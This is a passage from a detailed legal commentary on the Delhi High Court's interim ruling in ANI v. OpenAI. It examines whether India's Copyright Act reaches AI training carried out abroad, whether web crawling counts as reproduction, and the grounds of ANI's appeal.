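Justice Bansal gave a further reason in paragraph 54, perhaps because the precedents fitted the output claim better. He said the scraping and training could not be "entirely divorced" from the output claim, since the outputs depend on the training and appear in Delhi. He was therefore "not inclined" to separate the two causes of action.

This is a sensible reason to hear both claims in one suit, since much of the evidence would overlap, but a weaker reason to apply the same country's law to both. If a French factory makes a faulty kettle that injures someone in Delhi, an Indian court may well need evidence about how the factory works, but that would not make Indian factory regulations apply in France.

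Paragraph 54 is also hard to reconcile with paragraphs 82–84, where the judge attributed the answers in the plaint to retrieval rather than memorised training text. The examples he had listed therefore lacked the connection that paragraph 54 relies on.

This may be because of the order in which he took the issues. He decided the question of place before examining the outputs, when ANI's allegation of memorisation was still before him. He later rejected the allegation but did not return to paragraph 54.

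Training still has a looser connection to the answers ChatGPT gives in India. ChatGPT could not turn a retrieved article into a readable answer unless OpenAI had first trained a model, and older ANI articles may have been in the training data. But answers in every other country depend on training in the same way. If that were enough, each country where people use ChatGPT could apply its own copyright law to the same training run, and OpenAI would have to comply with all of them. Evidence that a model had memorised older ANI stories and repeated them to users in Delhi would connect training to India much more closely, and ANI may still produce it at trial.

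### How the finding could be defended

One defence of Justice Bansal's finding is that it was narrow. In paragraph 55 he wrote that, on a prima facie view, it "cannot be said at this stage" that the court lacks territorial jurisdiction, or that the alleged infringement through training "would involve extra-territorial application of the Indian Copyright Act". In other words, he found that OpenAI had not yet shown the Act to be inapplicable, but he did not hold that it applies.

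The Supreme Court's decision in *Exphar* supports this kind of caution. In that case, a dispute over the packaging of a malaria medicine, the Delhi High Court had declined jurisdiction after accepting the defendants' statement that they did not sell the goods in Delhi. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that when a defendant objects to jurisdiction before trial, the court must assume that the claimant's facts are true and ask whether it would still lack jurisdiction. *Exphar* is about which court can hear a suit, not how far the Act reaches. But the reason for the rule also applies to OpenAI's objection, because OpenAI knows where its crawlers ran and what they saved, and ANI does not.

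Justice Bansal counted temporary storage as reproduction, so if a computer in India saved ANI's pages even briefly before sending them to the United States, ANI could rely on that copying in India without needing the chain-of-events reasoning. OpenAI would then have to defend the copy as fair dealing.

Caution is only a partial defence of the finding, though. ANI needed a prima facie case to get its injunction, and OpenAI's failure to rule one out does not establish one. Paragraph 51 also goes further than paragraph 55 by calling OpenAI's argument "untenable". A judge who only wanted to leave the matter for trial could have said that the facts were unclear.

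A more ambitious defence is that copying over the internet differs from photocopying a cookbook that has already reached Houston. When a crawler fetches a page, the request, the sending and the saving can be parts of one automatic operation that takes less than a second. If data leaves a disk in Mumbai and a program writes it to a disk in Texas, a court could reasonably say that the copying happened in both places. Indian law would then apply to conduct that took place partly in India, which is consistent with the judge's concession that the Act has no force abroad.

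This is probably the best reading of paragraph 51, but Justice Bansal did not say that the reproduction took place partly in India, or explain why the sender's location should count when the sender is an innocent publisher. This reading would also protect publishers unevenly. An Indian newspaper that hosts its website in Mumbai would have a claim under Indian law, while a rival that hosts its site in Singapore might not, even if the same crawler copied both.

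## Does India's Copyright Act stop at the border?

OpenAI and Justice Bansal agree that the Copyright Act has no force outside India, but they disagree about whether that defeats ANI's training claim. OpenAI raised the issue again in its filing of 21 November 2026.

The main public source for the contents of OpenAI's filing is a Reuters report, which also ran as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI training* (2026). It quotes one sentence about territory: "The training claim admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India." OpenAI also argues that merely accessing content does not breach copyright. ANI told Reuters that Indian law applies because the training starts with taking content from ANI's website in India. ANI also objected to a company with billions in earnings relying on fair dealing, which is a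 separate issue from territory.

Nobody in the case disputed that OpenAI trained its models in the United States, as Guadamuz notes on TechnoLlama. But OpenAI and the judge described the training claim differently. OpenAI told the judge that the claim concerned the use of data "on servers located outside India", which makes the foreign location part of the claim. The judge's own definition doesn't mention a place (Delhi High Court judgment, para 6), so it leaves open where the copying began. ANI can accept that the training happened in the United States without accepting that OpenAI made every copy there.

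ANI's reply is also ambiguous, because "ANI's website in India" could mean a website on an Indian server, which would help ANI, or just an Indian company's website.

### What the text of the Act supports

OpenAI's lawyers relied on section 1(2), under which the Act "extends to the whole of India" (para 36.3). This clause is of little help in deciding whether the Act covers servers abroad. Most Indian statutes have a similar clause, usually to specify which parts of the country the law covers. Many older Acts, for example, excluded Jammu and Kashmir.

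Other sections of the Act, as published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, give OpenAI stronger support. Under section 13(1), copyright subsists "throughout India". Section 14 defines copyright as the exclusive right to do certain things with a work, or to authorise others to do them. Under section 16, nobody has copyright except under this Act or some other law in force. Together, these sections mean that ANI's Indian copyright is created by an Indian statute, exists in India and is separate from its American copyright.

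ANI could answer that section 14 gives the owner the exclusive right "to reproduce the work" and does not add "in India". Parliament included those words in the Patents Act 1970, which lets a patent holder stop others from making or selling the invention in India. Parliament may therefore have meant the right in section 14 to be wider.

The problem with this argument is that if section 14 covers copying anywhere, it covers copying that has no connection with India. The Act also protects many foreign works, because section 40 lets the government extend it to them. An American novelist could then use Indian law against someone who photocopied her book in Brazil. It is hard to believe that Parliament intended this, and neither ANI nor the judge claimed that the Act applies so broadly.

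Section 13(2) of the Act sets out which works India protects, but not where that protection applies. A published work qualifies if it was first published in India or its author was an Indian citizen. An Indian article is therefore not protected by Indian law abroad merely because of its origin. For example, an Indian citizen who first publishes a novel in London gets an Indian copyright that she can use against a pirate in Chennai, but she needs British law to act against a pirate in London.

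Similarly, Section 19 requires a contract that assigns copyright (transfers ownership of it) to state the territory it covers. If the contract doesn't, the law presumes that the assignment covers only India.

### Copies that come back to India

Parliament dealt with copying abroad by restricting imports. Section 51, reproduced in LawX's *Section 51 of The Copyright Act, 1957*, makes it an infringement to import infringing copies into India, except for one copy for the importer's private and domestic use.

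If printing a book in Singapore without permission already infringed the Indian Act, the owner could sue the printer under that Act whether or not any copies reached India, and a separate rule on importing would be less necessary. The Act's import rule is therefore some evidence for OpenAI's reading. It is not conclusive, because the importer and the printer are often different people, and Parliament may have wanted owners to be able to sue both.

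The definition of "infringing copy" in section 2(m) makes the inference stronger. It covers a copy "made or imported in contravention of the provisions of this Act", so importing alone can make a copy infringing. In *Penguin Books v. India Book Distributors* (1984), the Delhi High Court stopped an Indian distributor from importing American editions of books for which Penguin held the exclusive Indian licence. The American publishers had printed the books lawfully, but bringing them into India infringed the Indian right.

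This provision also shows why AI training is a harder case than book piracy. For most of the Act's history, someone who copied a work abroad could do little damage to its Indian market without sending copies to India or broadcasting the work there, and the Act covered both. But OpenAI can now copy articles in America, train a language model on them, and sell Indians a service that never gives them a copy. According to Justice Bansal's provisional findings, this is roughly what happened.

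This is probably ANI's best policy argument, but it doesn't bring the training within section 51, which requires an infringing copy to enter India. ANI might try to show at trial that the model contains its articles and is therefore such a copy. Even then, a ChatGPT user in Delhi normally receives an answer from a model running elsewhere, not the model itself.

### The Berne Convention

India and the United States both belong to the Berne Convention. Under Article 5(2), the extent of protection is "governed exclusively by the laws of the country where protection is claimed".

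ANI is claiming protection in a Delhi court, so it could try to argue that this sentence means the law of the country where the owner sues. Most scholars read the phrase as meaning the country *for which* the owner claims protection. Under their reading, if a French photographer complains about copying in Japan, Japanese law decides whether the copying was lawful, even if a Paris court hears the case.

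The usual reading makes better sense of the treaty. Otherwise, a claimant with a choice of courts could change whether an act was lawful by choosing where to sue, long after the defendant had acted. The word "exclusively" would also mean little if Indian and American law both applied to the same copy made in Texas.

Article 5(2) therefore supports OpenAI, but only indirectly. In India a treaty is not enforceable law until Parliament enacts it, and courts mostly use treaties to help interpret statutes. Justice Bansal used Article 9 of the same treaty this way to work out his test of fairness. An appeal court could do the same with Article 5(2) if it found the reach of section 14 unclear, but it could not use the treaty to override any clear instruction from Parliament.

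### How Parliament writes a law that reaches abroad

Courts in India, as in many other countries, presume that a legislature is regulating conduct in its own territory unless the statute indicates otherwise. The presumption spares people from being subject to several countries' conflicting laws. Parliament can displace it, and has done so in several statutes by specifying what connection with India is required.

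The Information Technology Act 2000 is the closest comparison. It covers a related subject, since one of its contraventions is copying data from a computer without permission. Its opening section has the same phrase as the Copyright Act about extending to the whole of India, but adds that the Act also applies to contraventions committed abroad. That addition would have been unnecessary if the phrase already covered conduct abroad. Section 75 limits the Act's application abroad to conduct involving a computer, computer system or network located in India.

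| Statute | Connection with India that brings in conduct abroad | Would similar words in the Copyright Act cover OpenAI's training? |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act 2000 | The conduct involves a computer in India | Probably, for articles fetched from an Indian server |
| Competition Act 2002 | The conduct harms, or is likely to harm, competition in an Indian market | Possibly, if ANI proved harm to its Indian business |
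| Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | The processing relates to offering goods or services to people in India | Probably, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT there |
| Copyright Act 1957 | No such clause | |

Justice Bansal's chain-of-events reasoning would be much easier to defend if the Copyright Act had a clause like section 75. The Act would then apply to a crawler in California that fetched a page from a server in Mumbai, because a computer in India was involved, and the court could move on to infringement. The Act has no such clause, and Justice Bansal came close to reading one into it.

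The missing clause carries little weight in the comparison with the data protection statute, because wording Parliament chose in 2023 is weak evidence of what a different Parliament meant in 1957, when nobody was copying newspapers over a network. The comparison with the Information Technology Act is better, because Parliament substantially amended the Copyright Act in 2012, twelve years after it had written section 75. The 2012 amendments dealt with digital matters such as temporary electronic storage and the circumvention of technical locks, but Parliament did not copy section 75, which was available as a model.

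Section 75 extends the reach only of the Information Technology Act. ANI might argue that a court should read that Act together with the Copyright Act, because the Delhi High Court said in the Telegram case that it had to interpret the Information Technology Act "harmoniously" with the remedies of copyright owners. That case, however, concerned whether Telegram could use rules on intermediaries to avoid naming infringers. Harmonious interpretation can prevent two statutes from defeating each other, but using it to apply section 75 to the Copyright Act would go much further.

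### Could India regulate training abroad?

India's Copyright Act could apply abroad. Under Article 245(2) of the Constitution, no law made by Parliament is invalid because it would operate outside India. A five-judge bench of the Supreme Court set the limits of this power in *GVK Industries* in 2011.

GVK was building a power station in Andhra Pradesh and paid a company in Switzerland for advice on raising a loan. The tax authorities wanted Indian tax on the fee, and GVK challenged the provision they relied on. The judges held that Parliament may legislate about events abroad only if those events have, or can be expected to have, a real connection with India or real consequences for people there. Lawyers call the required connection a nexus.

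A statute on overseas AI training would surely pass this test, because ANI does business in India and OpenAI has many users there. If OpenAI were arguing that India lacks the power to regulate the training, it would probably lose.

But OpenAI doesn't need that argument. Article 245(2) protects an extraterritorial law made by Parliament from being struck down on that ground, but it doesn't make every Act extraterritorial. *GVK Industries* concerned Parliament's power to make such laws, while this dispute is about whether Parliament used that power in the 1957 Act or its later amendments. If a nexus with India alone were enough to extend a statute abroad, Parliament would not have needed section 75 of the Information Technology Act.

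ANI could use the nexus test more modestly. It could argue that the presumption that a statute does not apply abroad should be weak when the connection with India is strong, so a court should resolve any doubt about section 14 in favour of the Indian copyright owner. This is a respectable argument, but it works only if the text of section 14 is really ambiguous.

It also needs the right kind of connection. In *State of Bombay v. R.M.D. Chamarbaugwala*, a 1957 case about state taxes, promoters ran a crossword competition from Bangalore, and the state of Bombay taxed the entry fees they collected from competitors in Bombay. The Supreme Court upheld the tax. It required that the connection with Bombay be real and that the liability be pertinent to that connection. Bombay residents filled in the crosswords and paid their fees in Bombay, so a tax on those fees was clearly pertinent.

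The case was about the powers of a state, but the second requirement is useful here. OpenAI's paying subscribers in Delhi are a real connection with India. A tax on their subscriptions would be pertinent to that connection, and so would liability for showing a subscriber an answer that copied an ANI article. Liability for making a copy in Texas is less obviously pertinent to somebody in Delhi later paying for ChatGPT.

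### Harm felt in India

Before the ruling, Gautam K.M., a partner at the law firm Krishnamurthy & Co in Mumbai, thought the court was likely to hear the case because ANI was in India and the alleged harm had occurred there (quoted in de Leon, 2025, *OpenAI*). He added that Indian courts had been willing to assert jurisdiction over foreign digital companies when the impact was local.

That was a good prediction about the court's power to hear the suit, but it is a poor guide to the reach of the statute, because an Indian owner suffers the loss in India wherever the copying takes place. If a printer in Lagos pirates a Delhi novelist's book and sells it only in Nigeria, the novelist still loses money in Delhi. If that loss were enough, Indian copyright law would apply to every unlicensed copy of an Indian work anywhere in the world.

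The idea could also hurt Indian developers. Justice Bansal wanted to protect companies like Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company he mentioned that launched an Indian language model in February 2026. If such a company relied on his finding of fair dealing to train in Bengaluru on a French newspaper, the newspaper's owner could argue that French law should govern the copying because the owner feels the harm in Paris. An Indian court would find it hard to reject that argument if it had applied Indian law to copying in Texas for the same reason.

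A test based on the Indian *market* is narrower and more attractive. It would exclude the Lagos printer but include a company that copies abroad in order to sell in India. The Competition Act uses roughly this kind of test, but Parliament wrote it and set the conditions for applying it. In copyright, the rules on importing and communicating works to the public already protect the Indian market, and both require something to happen in India.

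Justice Bansal worried that infringers would evade the Act by moving the last step of copying to servers abroad. If an Indian company did this, the copyright owner might still have a claim. Section 14 gives the owner the exclusive right to *authorise* copying as well as to do it, and a court could consider whether directors in Delhi who ordered the copying had authorised it in India. That might not settle the matter, because the court would still have to decide whether the owner's Indian right covered copying done abroad. The argument would be of little use against OpenAI anyway, unless someone in India decided to copy ANI's articles.

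### Training and answers as separate acts

Guadamuz likes most of the July ruling, and the territorial finding is the only part he calls "dubious". He thinks there are good reasons to treat training and outputs as separate acts, and that joining them in one chain does exactly what the limit on extraterritorial reach exists to prevent. Krishna Ravi Srinivas and Feba Sara Vinu, of NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad, make a similar criticism in LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (2026). They write that the ruling "conflates training and output" and lets an Indian court reach conduct that took place largely abroad if any step in the chain is connected to India.

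Both criticisms conflate two parts of the judgment. ChatGPT's answers appear only in paragraph 54, not in the chain in paragraph 51. Guadamuz's objection therefore applies mainly to paragraph 54, and someone could accept it and still believe that the copying itself took place partly in India.

The objection seems right when applied to paragraph 54. OpenAI finished collecting GPT-4's training data about seven months before ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so there were no ChatGPT answers in Delhi or anywhere else when OpenAI made the copies. If the copying falls under Indian law because of those answers, the copies were outside the Act when OpenAI made them and came within it months later, when the company launched a product. If OpenAI had not offered ChatGPT in India, the copies would never have come within the Act.

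Some legal wrongs depend on what happens after the initial act, possibly in another country. Libel requires a reader, so a newspaper printed in one country can defame someone in another when people there read it. Fraud requires a victim who relies on the lie. But reproduction under section 14(a)(i) is complete when somebody stores the work, whatever happens afterwards in India or elsewhere. Justice Bansal himself held that the reason for storing it makes no difference (para 149).

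A defender of paragraph 54 could say that ANI is also complaining about training that continues today, which OpenAI funds partly with Indian subscriptions. That addresses the timing problem, but funding the copying with money from India does not mean it takes place there.

Guadamuz himself thinks courts may be moving towards letting lawsuits proceed where people experience the effects of training, and he could well be right about where publishers will be able to sue. His objection is about which country's law should then decide the case.

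### Looking for an act in India

OpenAI has the stronger legal argument. The text of the Act, the rule on importing, the usual reading of the Berne Convention and the comparison with the Information Technology Act all support its position that the Copyright Act does not cover copying abroad. The Constitution shows only that Parliament could have extended the Act that far. If OpenAI did all its copying outside India, the training claim under Indian law should fail. Harm to ANI, sales to Indian users and the fear of evasion are not legal grounds for applying the Act to that copying.

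The factual part of OpenAI's statement is less certain. AZB & Partners note that whether the Act governs "all aspects" of overseas training remains open for trial. The answer may well differ between those aspects. If a crawler saved ANI's pages in India, or if OpenAI stored or processed training text in an Indian data centre, a relevant act would have taken place in India. There is no public evidence of either.

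Without such evidence, ANI would need the court to accept that copying from an Indian server takes place both in India and in the country where the copy is received. That depends partly on whether copyright covers fetching a page.

ChatGPT's answers may involve another act in India, but this would not help the training claim, because a court could accept that and still hold that American law alone governs the training. Section 14 also gives owners the exclusive right to communicate a work to the public, and under section 2(ff) making the work available is enough, even if nobody looks at it. Srinivas and Vinu think future disputes will concentrate on whether a chatbot does this when it retrieves an article and shows it to a user. The judge left the point undecided, and Guadamuz doubts that retrieval qualifies. If it does, the communication would most naturally be located where the public is,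 so having a server in Texas would be a poor defence to a claim about users in Delhi.

If ANI proved that a copy was made in India, Indian law would govern that copy, but the Act would not necessarily govern the months of training that followed on American servers.

ANI may already have some of the evidence. Web servers commonly record the network address of every visitor, so old logs from aninews.in could show roughly where OpenAI's crawlers were when they requested its pages. The logs would not cover articles that OpenAI took from subscribers' websites or from a ready-made collection, so ANI would need OpenAI's records for those.

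## Is fetching a web page an act that copyright controls?

If OpenAI is right that Indian copyright law does not cover training abroad, ANI's training claim can rest only on the fetching of its pages, the one step that might have happened in India. OpenAI's second argument is that merely accessing content does not breach copyright, so even if its crawlers accessed ANI's articles in India, they did nothing there that the Copyright Act forbids. If both arguments succeed, ANI has no training claim under Indian law.

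ANI responded in a statement to Reuters that training starts with taking content from ANI's website in India. "Taking" could mean requesting a page or keeping a copy of it, and the Act treats the two very differently.

### What section 14 gives the owner

Under section 14(a) of the Act, in the text published by WIPO, the owner of a literary work such as a news article has the exclusive right to:

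- reproduce it in any material form, including by storing it electronically;
- issue copies to the public, other than copies already in circulation;
- perform it in public or communicate it to the public;
- make a film or sound recording of it;
- translate it;
- adapt it;
- do any of these things with a translation or adaptation.

Requesting, receiving and reading a work are not on the list. Someone who reads a pirated novel in a bookshop does not infringe copyright, although the shopkeeper who sells it does. The right to communicate a work does not help ANI either, because ANI itself communicates the page when a crawler fetches it from aninews.in.

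OpenAI argued more broadly before Justice Bansal that section 14 contains no exclusive right to "use" a work (Delhi High Court judgment, para 61.3). Copyright in India exists only as the Act provides, so a court can't add a right of access just because access has become valuable. In April 2026, while the judgment was pending, SpicyIP made much the same point, that the issue is whether anyone has infringed a section 14 right.

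The Act deals with access in one place. Section 65A, reproduced in Union of India's *Section 65A in The Copyright Act, 1957*, makes it a crime to circumvent "an effective technological measure" that protects an owner's rights, such as a paywall that demands a password. The penalty is a fine and up to two years in prison. But the offence requires an intention to infringe, and the section exempts anyone acting for a purpose that the Act does not expressly prohibit. Whether opening a locked page is an offence therefore depends on what the person means to do with the page, which supports OpenAI's argument.

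Section 65A would be of little use to ANI anyway. ANI did not allege that OpenAI broke through a paywall, and it had not blocked OpenAI's crawlers from its site (paras 200 and 262). Another publisher might have a stronger claim. Many sites have a robots.txt file listing the pages that crawlers should leave alone, but a crawler can ignore the file, so it is hard to call it an effective measure. A server that turns known crawlers away is closer to one, and a company that disguised its crawler to get past such a server would be at more risk. Even then, if training is fair dealing, as Justice Bansal provisionally held, the company could argue that it never intended to infringe.

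### Why a crawler does more than access

To build a training set, a crawler receives a page into working memory and then normally writes it to a disk, and that storage is reproduction. OpenAI's argument is right about access, but it doesn't excuse storing the page. Its practical use is in the dispute over where the copying took place. If fetching the page was lawful and the crawler saved it in the United States, OpenAI did nothing in India that the Act prohibits.

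Access and copying are also harder to separate than OpenAI's argument suggests. Suppose a woman in Delhi opens ANI's report of a cricket match on her phone. The phone holds the text in its memory, and the browser usually saves another copy in its cache so that the page loads faster next time. Justice Bansal held that temporary storage counts as reproduction. On that view, she reproduces the report just by reading it on her phone, and needs some provision to excuse her.

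Section 52 has two provisions on brief storage, which appear in *Exceptions To Infringement Under Copyright Act, 1957* from DPIIT, the government department responsible for copyright. Section 52(1)(b) permits "transient or incidental storage" of a work "purely in the technical process of electronic transmission or communication to the public". This covers the copies network equipment makes while passing a page along. It probably covers the woman's phone too, although the clause mentions transmitting and not reading. She could also argue that a publisher who puts a page on the open web consents to the copying a browser must do to display it. ANI told the judge that publishing something openly does not license everyone to use it without restriction (para 57.6). That is right, but permission to read is much narrower than a licence for unrestricted use.

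Section 52(1)(c) permits transient or incidental storage for "providing electronic links, access or integration", which suits a service such as a search engine. It has more conditions:

- The right holder must not have expressly prohibited the links or access.
- The person responsible must not know, or have reasonable grounds for believing, that the stored copy is an infringing one.
- If the owner complains in writing, that person must stop facilitating access for 21 days, and can resume if no court order has arrived by then.

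Neither clause appears to protect a training set. Ramanujan and the Indian Music Industry both told the judge that training copies were not transient or incidental (paras 135.3 and 140.6). The judge did not have to decide, because OpenAI relied on fair dealing instead (para 155). OpenAI had called its storage an "intermediate step", but an intermediate copy can still last for years. The company also told the court that it must preserve its training data under American law (para 258.1), which would make the copies hard to describe as transient. They are not incidental either, since collecting text is the purpose of the crawl.

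Section 52(1)(c) might help OpenAI more with retrieval, when ChatGPT briefly stores a fetched article to answer a question and link to the source. This argument is relevant to the claim about ChatGPT's output, but it would not excuse keeping a lasting corpus.

Section 52(1)(b) also creates a problem for ANI that the judgment does not discuss. If a page travels from a server in Mumbai to a crawler in Virginia, equipment in India may make several brief copies on the way. ANI might want to rely on these as the Indian part of the infringement, but section 52(1)(b) permits exactly this kind of copy. ANI could reply that the word "purely" excludes a transmission whose real purpose is to build a training set. However, a router handles the page in the same way whoever asked for it. If the exception depended on the recipient's plans, an Indian network company could not know whether its equipment was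 infringing.

### What the Meltwater cases decided about browsing

Courts in Britain and the European Union have considered whether reading a web page infringes copyright. The dispute involved Meltwater, a media monitoring company whose programs searched news sites for words its customers chose, such as a client's name. Its reports gave the headline of each matching article, the opening words and a short extract. The Newspaper Licensing Agency, which collects fees for British newspapers, said that the customers needed their own licences, in addition to Meltwater's. The Public Relations Consultants Association, whose members used the service, disagreed.

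The High Court in London ruled for the newspapers in 2010, and the Court of Appeal largely agreed. By the time the case reached the UK Supreme Court, the dispute was about customers who only read the reports on Meltwater's website. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that they did not need a licence to do so. The customers' computers copied the text to the screen and the cache, but the judges found that these copies fell under an exception for temporary copies, which Britain had adopted from an EU directive. They thought it would be odd if people could lawfully read an article on paper but not on a screen. Because the point affected internet users across the EU, they referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which agreed in June 2014.

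This supports OpenAI's claim that access alone does not infringe, but the reasoning shows why a crawler is different. The exception covered copies that a computer makes automatically so that a person can view a page, and that it later discards or overwrites without anyone's intervention. The Supreme Court contrasted this with deliberately downloading or printing the page. A customer who received the same report by email did need a licence, because the email stayed on the customer's computer until somebody deleted it. A training corpus is much closer to the email, because the developer saves the pages on purpose and keeps them for later processing.

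The British case was also about Meltwater's readers and not its crawler. Meltwater itself had accepted that it needed a licence. In 2013, a New York court rejected Meltwater's fair use defence against a similar claim by the Associated Press.

Justice Bansal mentioned Meltwater only when considering ChatGPT's answers. He cited the 2010 High Court decision alongside *Infopaq*, an EU case about a Danish monitoring company, and found both of little relevance because those companies had reproduced extracts word for word (para 123). *Infopaq* is more useful on storage, because the European court held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the technical process needs and the process then deletes it automatically. An Indian court would not have to follow any of these decisions, and the European exception, unlike section 52(1)(b), expressly covers copies that enable a "lawful use".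 But nothing in the Indian clause would make it more generous to someone who keeps the copy.

### One article and four routes to a training set

If saving is the act that matters, the place where a crawler first saves an article could decide whether Indian law applies. The table shows four routes that ANI's cricket report could take. "First lasting copy" means the first copy that someone other than ANI or its contractors keeps after the page arrives.

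| Route | Where the first lasting copy arises | Who makes it | What Indian law could attach to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI's server is in Mumbai and OpenAI's crawler is in Virginia | Virginia | OpenAI | The sending of the page from Mumbai, if a court treats sending and saving as one act |
| A server in Virginia delivers the page to OpenAI's crawler there | Virginia | OpenAI | Probably nothing |
| OpenAI downloads the page from Common Crawl's archive | Wherever Common Crawl first saved it | Common Crawl | Common Crawl's copy, if it saved the page in India |
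| OpenAI's crawler is in Mumbai | Mumbai | OpenAI | The saved copy itself, under section 14 |

The Mumbai-to-Virginia route best fits both ANI's statement to Reuters and the judge's chain-of-events reasoning. But each step in India has an innocent explanation. ANI's own server sends the page, as ANI set it up to do, and section 52(1)(b) excuses the brief copies made during transmission. ANI would have to persuade a court that sending and saving the page are a single act, and then identify which of the copyright owner's rights that act infringed in India.

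The Virginia-to-Virginia route is possible even if ANI's main server is in India, as it may well be. Many news sites pay a content delivery network to keep copies of their pages on servers around the world, so that each reader gets the page from somewhere nearby. If ANI does this, a crawler in Virginia would often receive the cricket report from a server in the same state. Only the article's origin would then connect the copying with India, and that is not enough to bring copying abroad within the Act.

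These networks also make the server's location a rather arbitrary test. When the local server has no recent copy of a page, it usually fetches one from the publisher's main server. If someone in Virginia had opened the cricket report a few minutes before the crawler arrived, the crawler would get the American copy. If nobody had, the crawler's request could cause a transmission from Mumbai. It is hard to see why OpenAI's liability under Indian law should depend on whether someone in Virginia had recently opened the same page.

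ANI says that training starts with taking content from its website. If OpenAI got that content through Common Crawl, an American non-profit organisation, then Common Crawl took it from the website, not OpenAI. This is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI has said that it used Common Crawl to train GPT-3, though that model is older than those in this case. If Common Crawl saved the page in India, Indian law could govern that copy, but ANI would still need a reason to hold OpenAI responsible for what another organisation did. The same would be true of any collection that someone else had compiled.

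A crawler running in Mumbai would give ANI a copy that OpenAI itself saved in India, which ANI lacks on the other routes. The location of ANI's server would not matter, so a French newspaper with a server in Paris could bring the same claim if India protected its articles. OpenAI might answer that the Indian machine only relayed pages to the United States. If the machine kept nothing, section 52(1)(b) would probably apply, but the answer looks weak if it collected pages on a disk and sent them on in batches. Under Justice Bansal's provisional findings, fair dealing would still protect the copy.

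The crawler's location therefore matters more than the website's, although ANI emphasised the website in its public statement. If ANI proved only that its pages came from Mumbai, it would still have to rely on a contested legal argument. Proving that OpenAI saved the pages there would largely answer the territorial objection for those copies.

### Did OpenAI access the articles "from India"?

SpicyIP objects that OpenAI accessed the works online and not "from India" as such. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what Justice Bansal meant by "from India", which could mean at least three things.

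He may have meant that OpenAI's crawler was in India when it requested the pages. That would be a good reason to apply Indian law if the crawler also saved them there, but the judgment cites no evidence that it was in India. He may instead have meant that the pages came from a server in India, which is the most natural reading of Ramanujan's submission about transmission "from India". That is possible, but the judgment cites no evidence for it either. Or "from India" may describe the works, because ANI is an Indian company reporting from India. Applying the Act on that basis would extend it to the copying of Indian works anywhere in the world.

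SpicyIP is right that putting an article online does not by itself show that a developer accessed it from India. But the objection goes too far if it means that online access has no location, because each page went from one physical machine to another, and both machines were somewhere. OpenAI can't consistently argue both that everything happened in the United States and that the internet makes location meaningless. The better criticism is that the judge relied on a geographical fact without identifying the evidence for it. If he meant the server's location, the delivery network example also suggests that this was a poor fact to rely on.

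### The facts the judgment lacks

The judgment leaves open several facts that would show which route ANI's articles took:

- where the servers that delivered ANI's pages were when crawlers requested them;
- where OpenAI's crawlers ran, and where they first saved what they received;
- which ANI articles OpenAI used for training, and when it collected them;
- whether those articles came from aninews.in, a subscriber's website or a collection such as Common Crawl.

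OpenAI's statements to the judge do not fill these gaps, because they concerned where it trained its models and kept its data (paras 36.2 and 49). Both could be abroad even if a crawler had first saved the pages somewhere else. The sentence Reuters quotes from the November filing is broader, since it places all the acts in the training claim outside India. If OpenAI means to include the crawling, it should be able to say where the crawlers were.

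Justice Bansal also noted that ANI had not given any example of an article that OpenAI had used for training, and he found "no factual foundation in the plaint" for infringement on that claim (para 202). He considered fair dealing only because of OpenAI's admission about temporary storage.

Some clues suggest that OpenAI's own crawlers visited ANI's site. OpenAI did not dispute that it took copies from freely available pages there (para 200), and a company would have less reason to block a site that its crawlers never visited. But this doesn't show where the crawlers were or rule out Common Crawl as a source for other articles.

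Each side could supply some of the missing information. ANI should know which company hosted its website in a given year and whether it used a delivery network. If it did, the network's records might show which server answered a particular request. OpenAI now publishes the network addresses of GPTBot, the crawler it uses to collect training data. These could help ANI recognise the crawler's visits in its server logs. But OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, more than a year after it stopped collecting data for GPT-4. For earlier visits, ANI would probably need OpenAI's internal records.

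Indian evidence law generally requires a party to prove facts that are especially within its own knowledge. At trial, this rule could help ANI by requiring OpenAI to prove where its crawlers were, but ANI could not rely on it for the location of its own website.

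## Why would OpenAI challenge a ruling it largely won?

OpenAI could have raised its territorial argument again at trial without challenging the July ruling, because Justice Bansal's findings are provisional. It had avoided an injunction, and its law firm, Khaitan & Co (2026), announced on 29 July that it had "successfully represented" the company. OpenAI's challenge makes most sense as a response to ANI's September appeal, which put the fair dealing finding at risk.

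### ANI's appeal

Jha reported in *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief* that ANI's appeal was listed for 8 September before Justices V. Kameswar Rao and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora. The court first heard it on 15 September, with Justice Avneesh Jhingan in place of Justice Rao. The judges issued notice, formally calling on OpenAI to respond. Another hearing was listed for 5 December, but no news outlet appears to have reported what happened at it by the end of that day.

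ANI's main ground is that section 52 of the Copyright Act is a closed list of permitted purposes. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports ANI's argument that "private or personal use, including research" doesn't cover large-scale commercial exploitation. This targets the judge's broad reading of "private", the weakest part of the fair dealing finding. The clause doesn't mention scale, so the point about scale is less convincing as a reading of the clause and may be stronger as an argument that the copying was unfair.

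ANI also argues that OpenAI has no right to copy and store its news just because anyone can read it online. Justice Bansal largely agreed and excused the storage only as fair dealing, so ANI will gain little from this ground unless it also defeats that defence.

Srivastava reports two further grounds that rely on OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI pays publishers such as the Financial Times for news content, and ANI says it is hard to see what those licences are for if the use is fair dealing. OpenAI could answer that a licence may cover other things, such as access to paywalled articles or permission to display them. ANI itself says the licences cover distribution as well as training. Proof that OpenAI paid separately for training on freely available articles would be much better evidence for ANI, but the terms are not public.

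ANI also points out that OpenAI called ANI's content a minuscule fraction of its training data. ANI argues that, if so, an injunction could hardly damage AI development. That seems a fair criticism of the judge's view that an order would seriously disrupt OpenAI, at least if the order covered only future training. OpenAI could reply that removing even a small source from an existing model may mean retraining it, and that other publishers would ask for the same order.

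None of the reported grounds concerns territory, since ANI won on that.

### How can a winner attack a finding?

In India, a party generally can't appeal solely because it disagrees with one of the court's reasons; it must challenge the order itself, as the Supreme Court held in *Ganga Bai v. Vijay Kumar* (1974). Justice Bansal refused the injunction, as OpenAI had asked, so OpenAI had no adverse order to appeal against.

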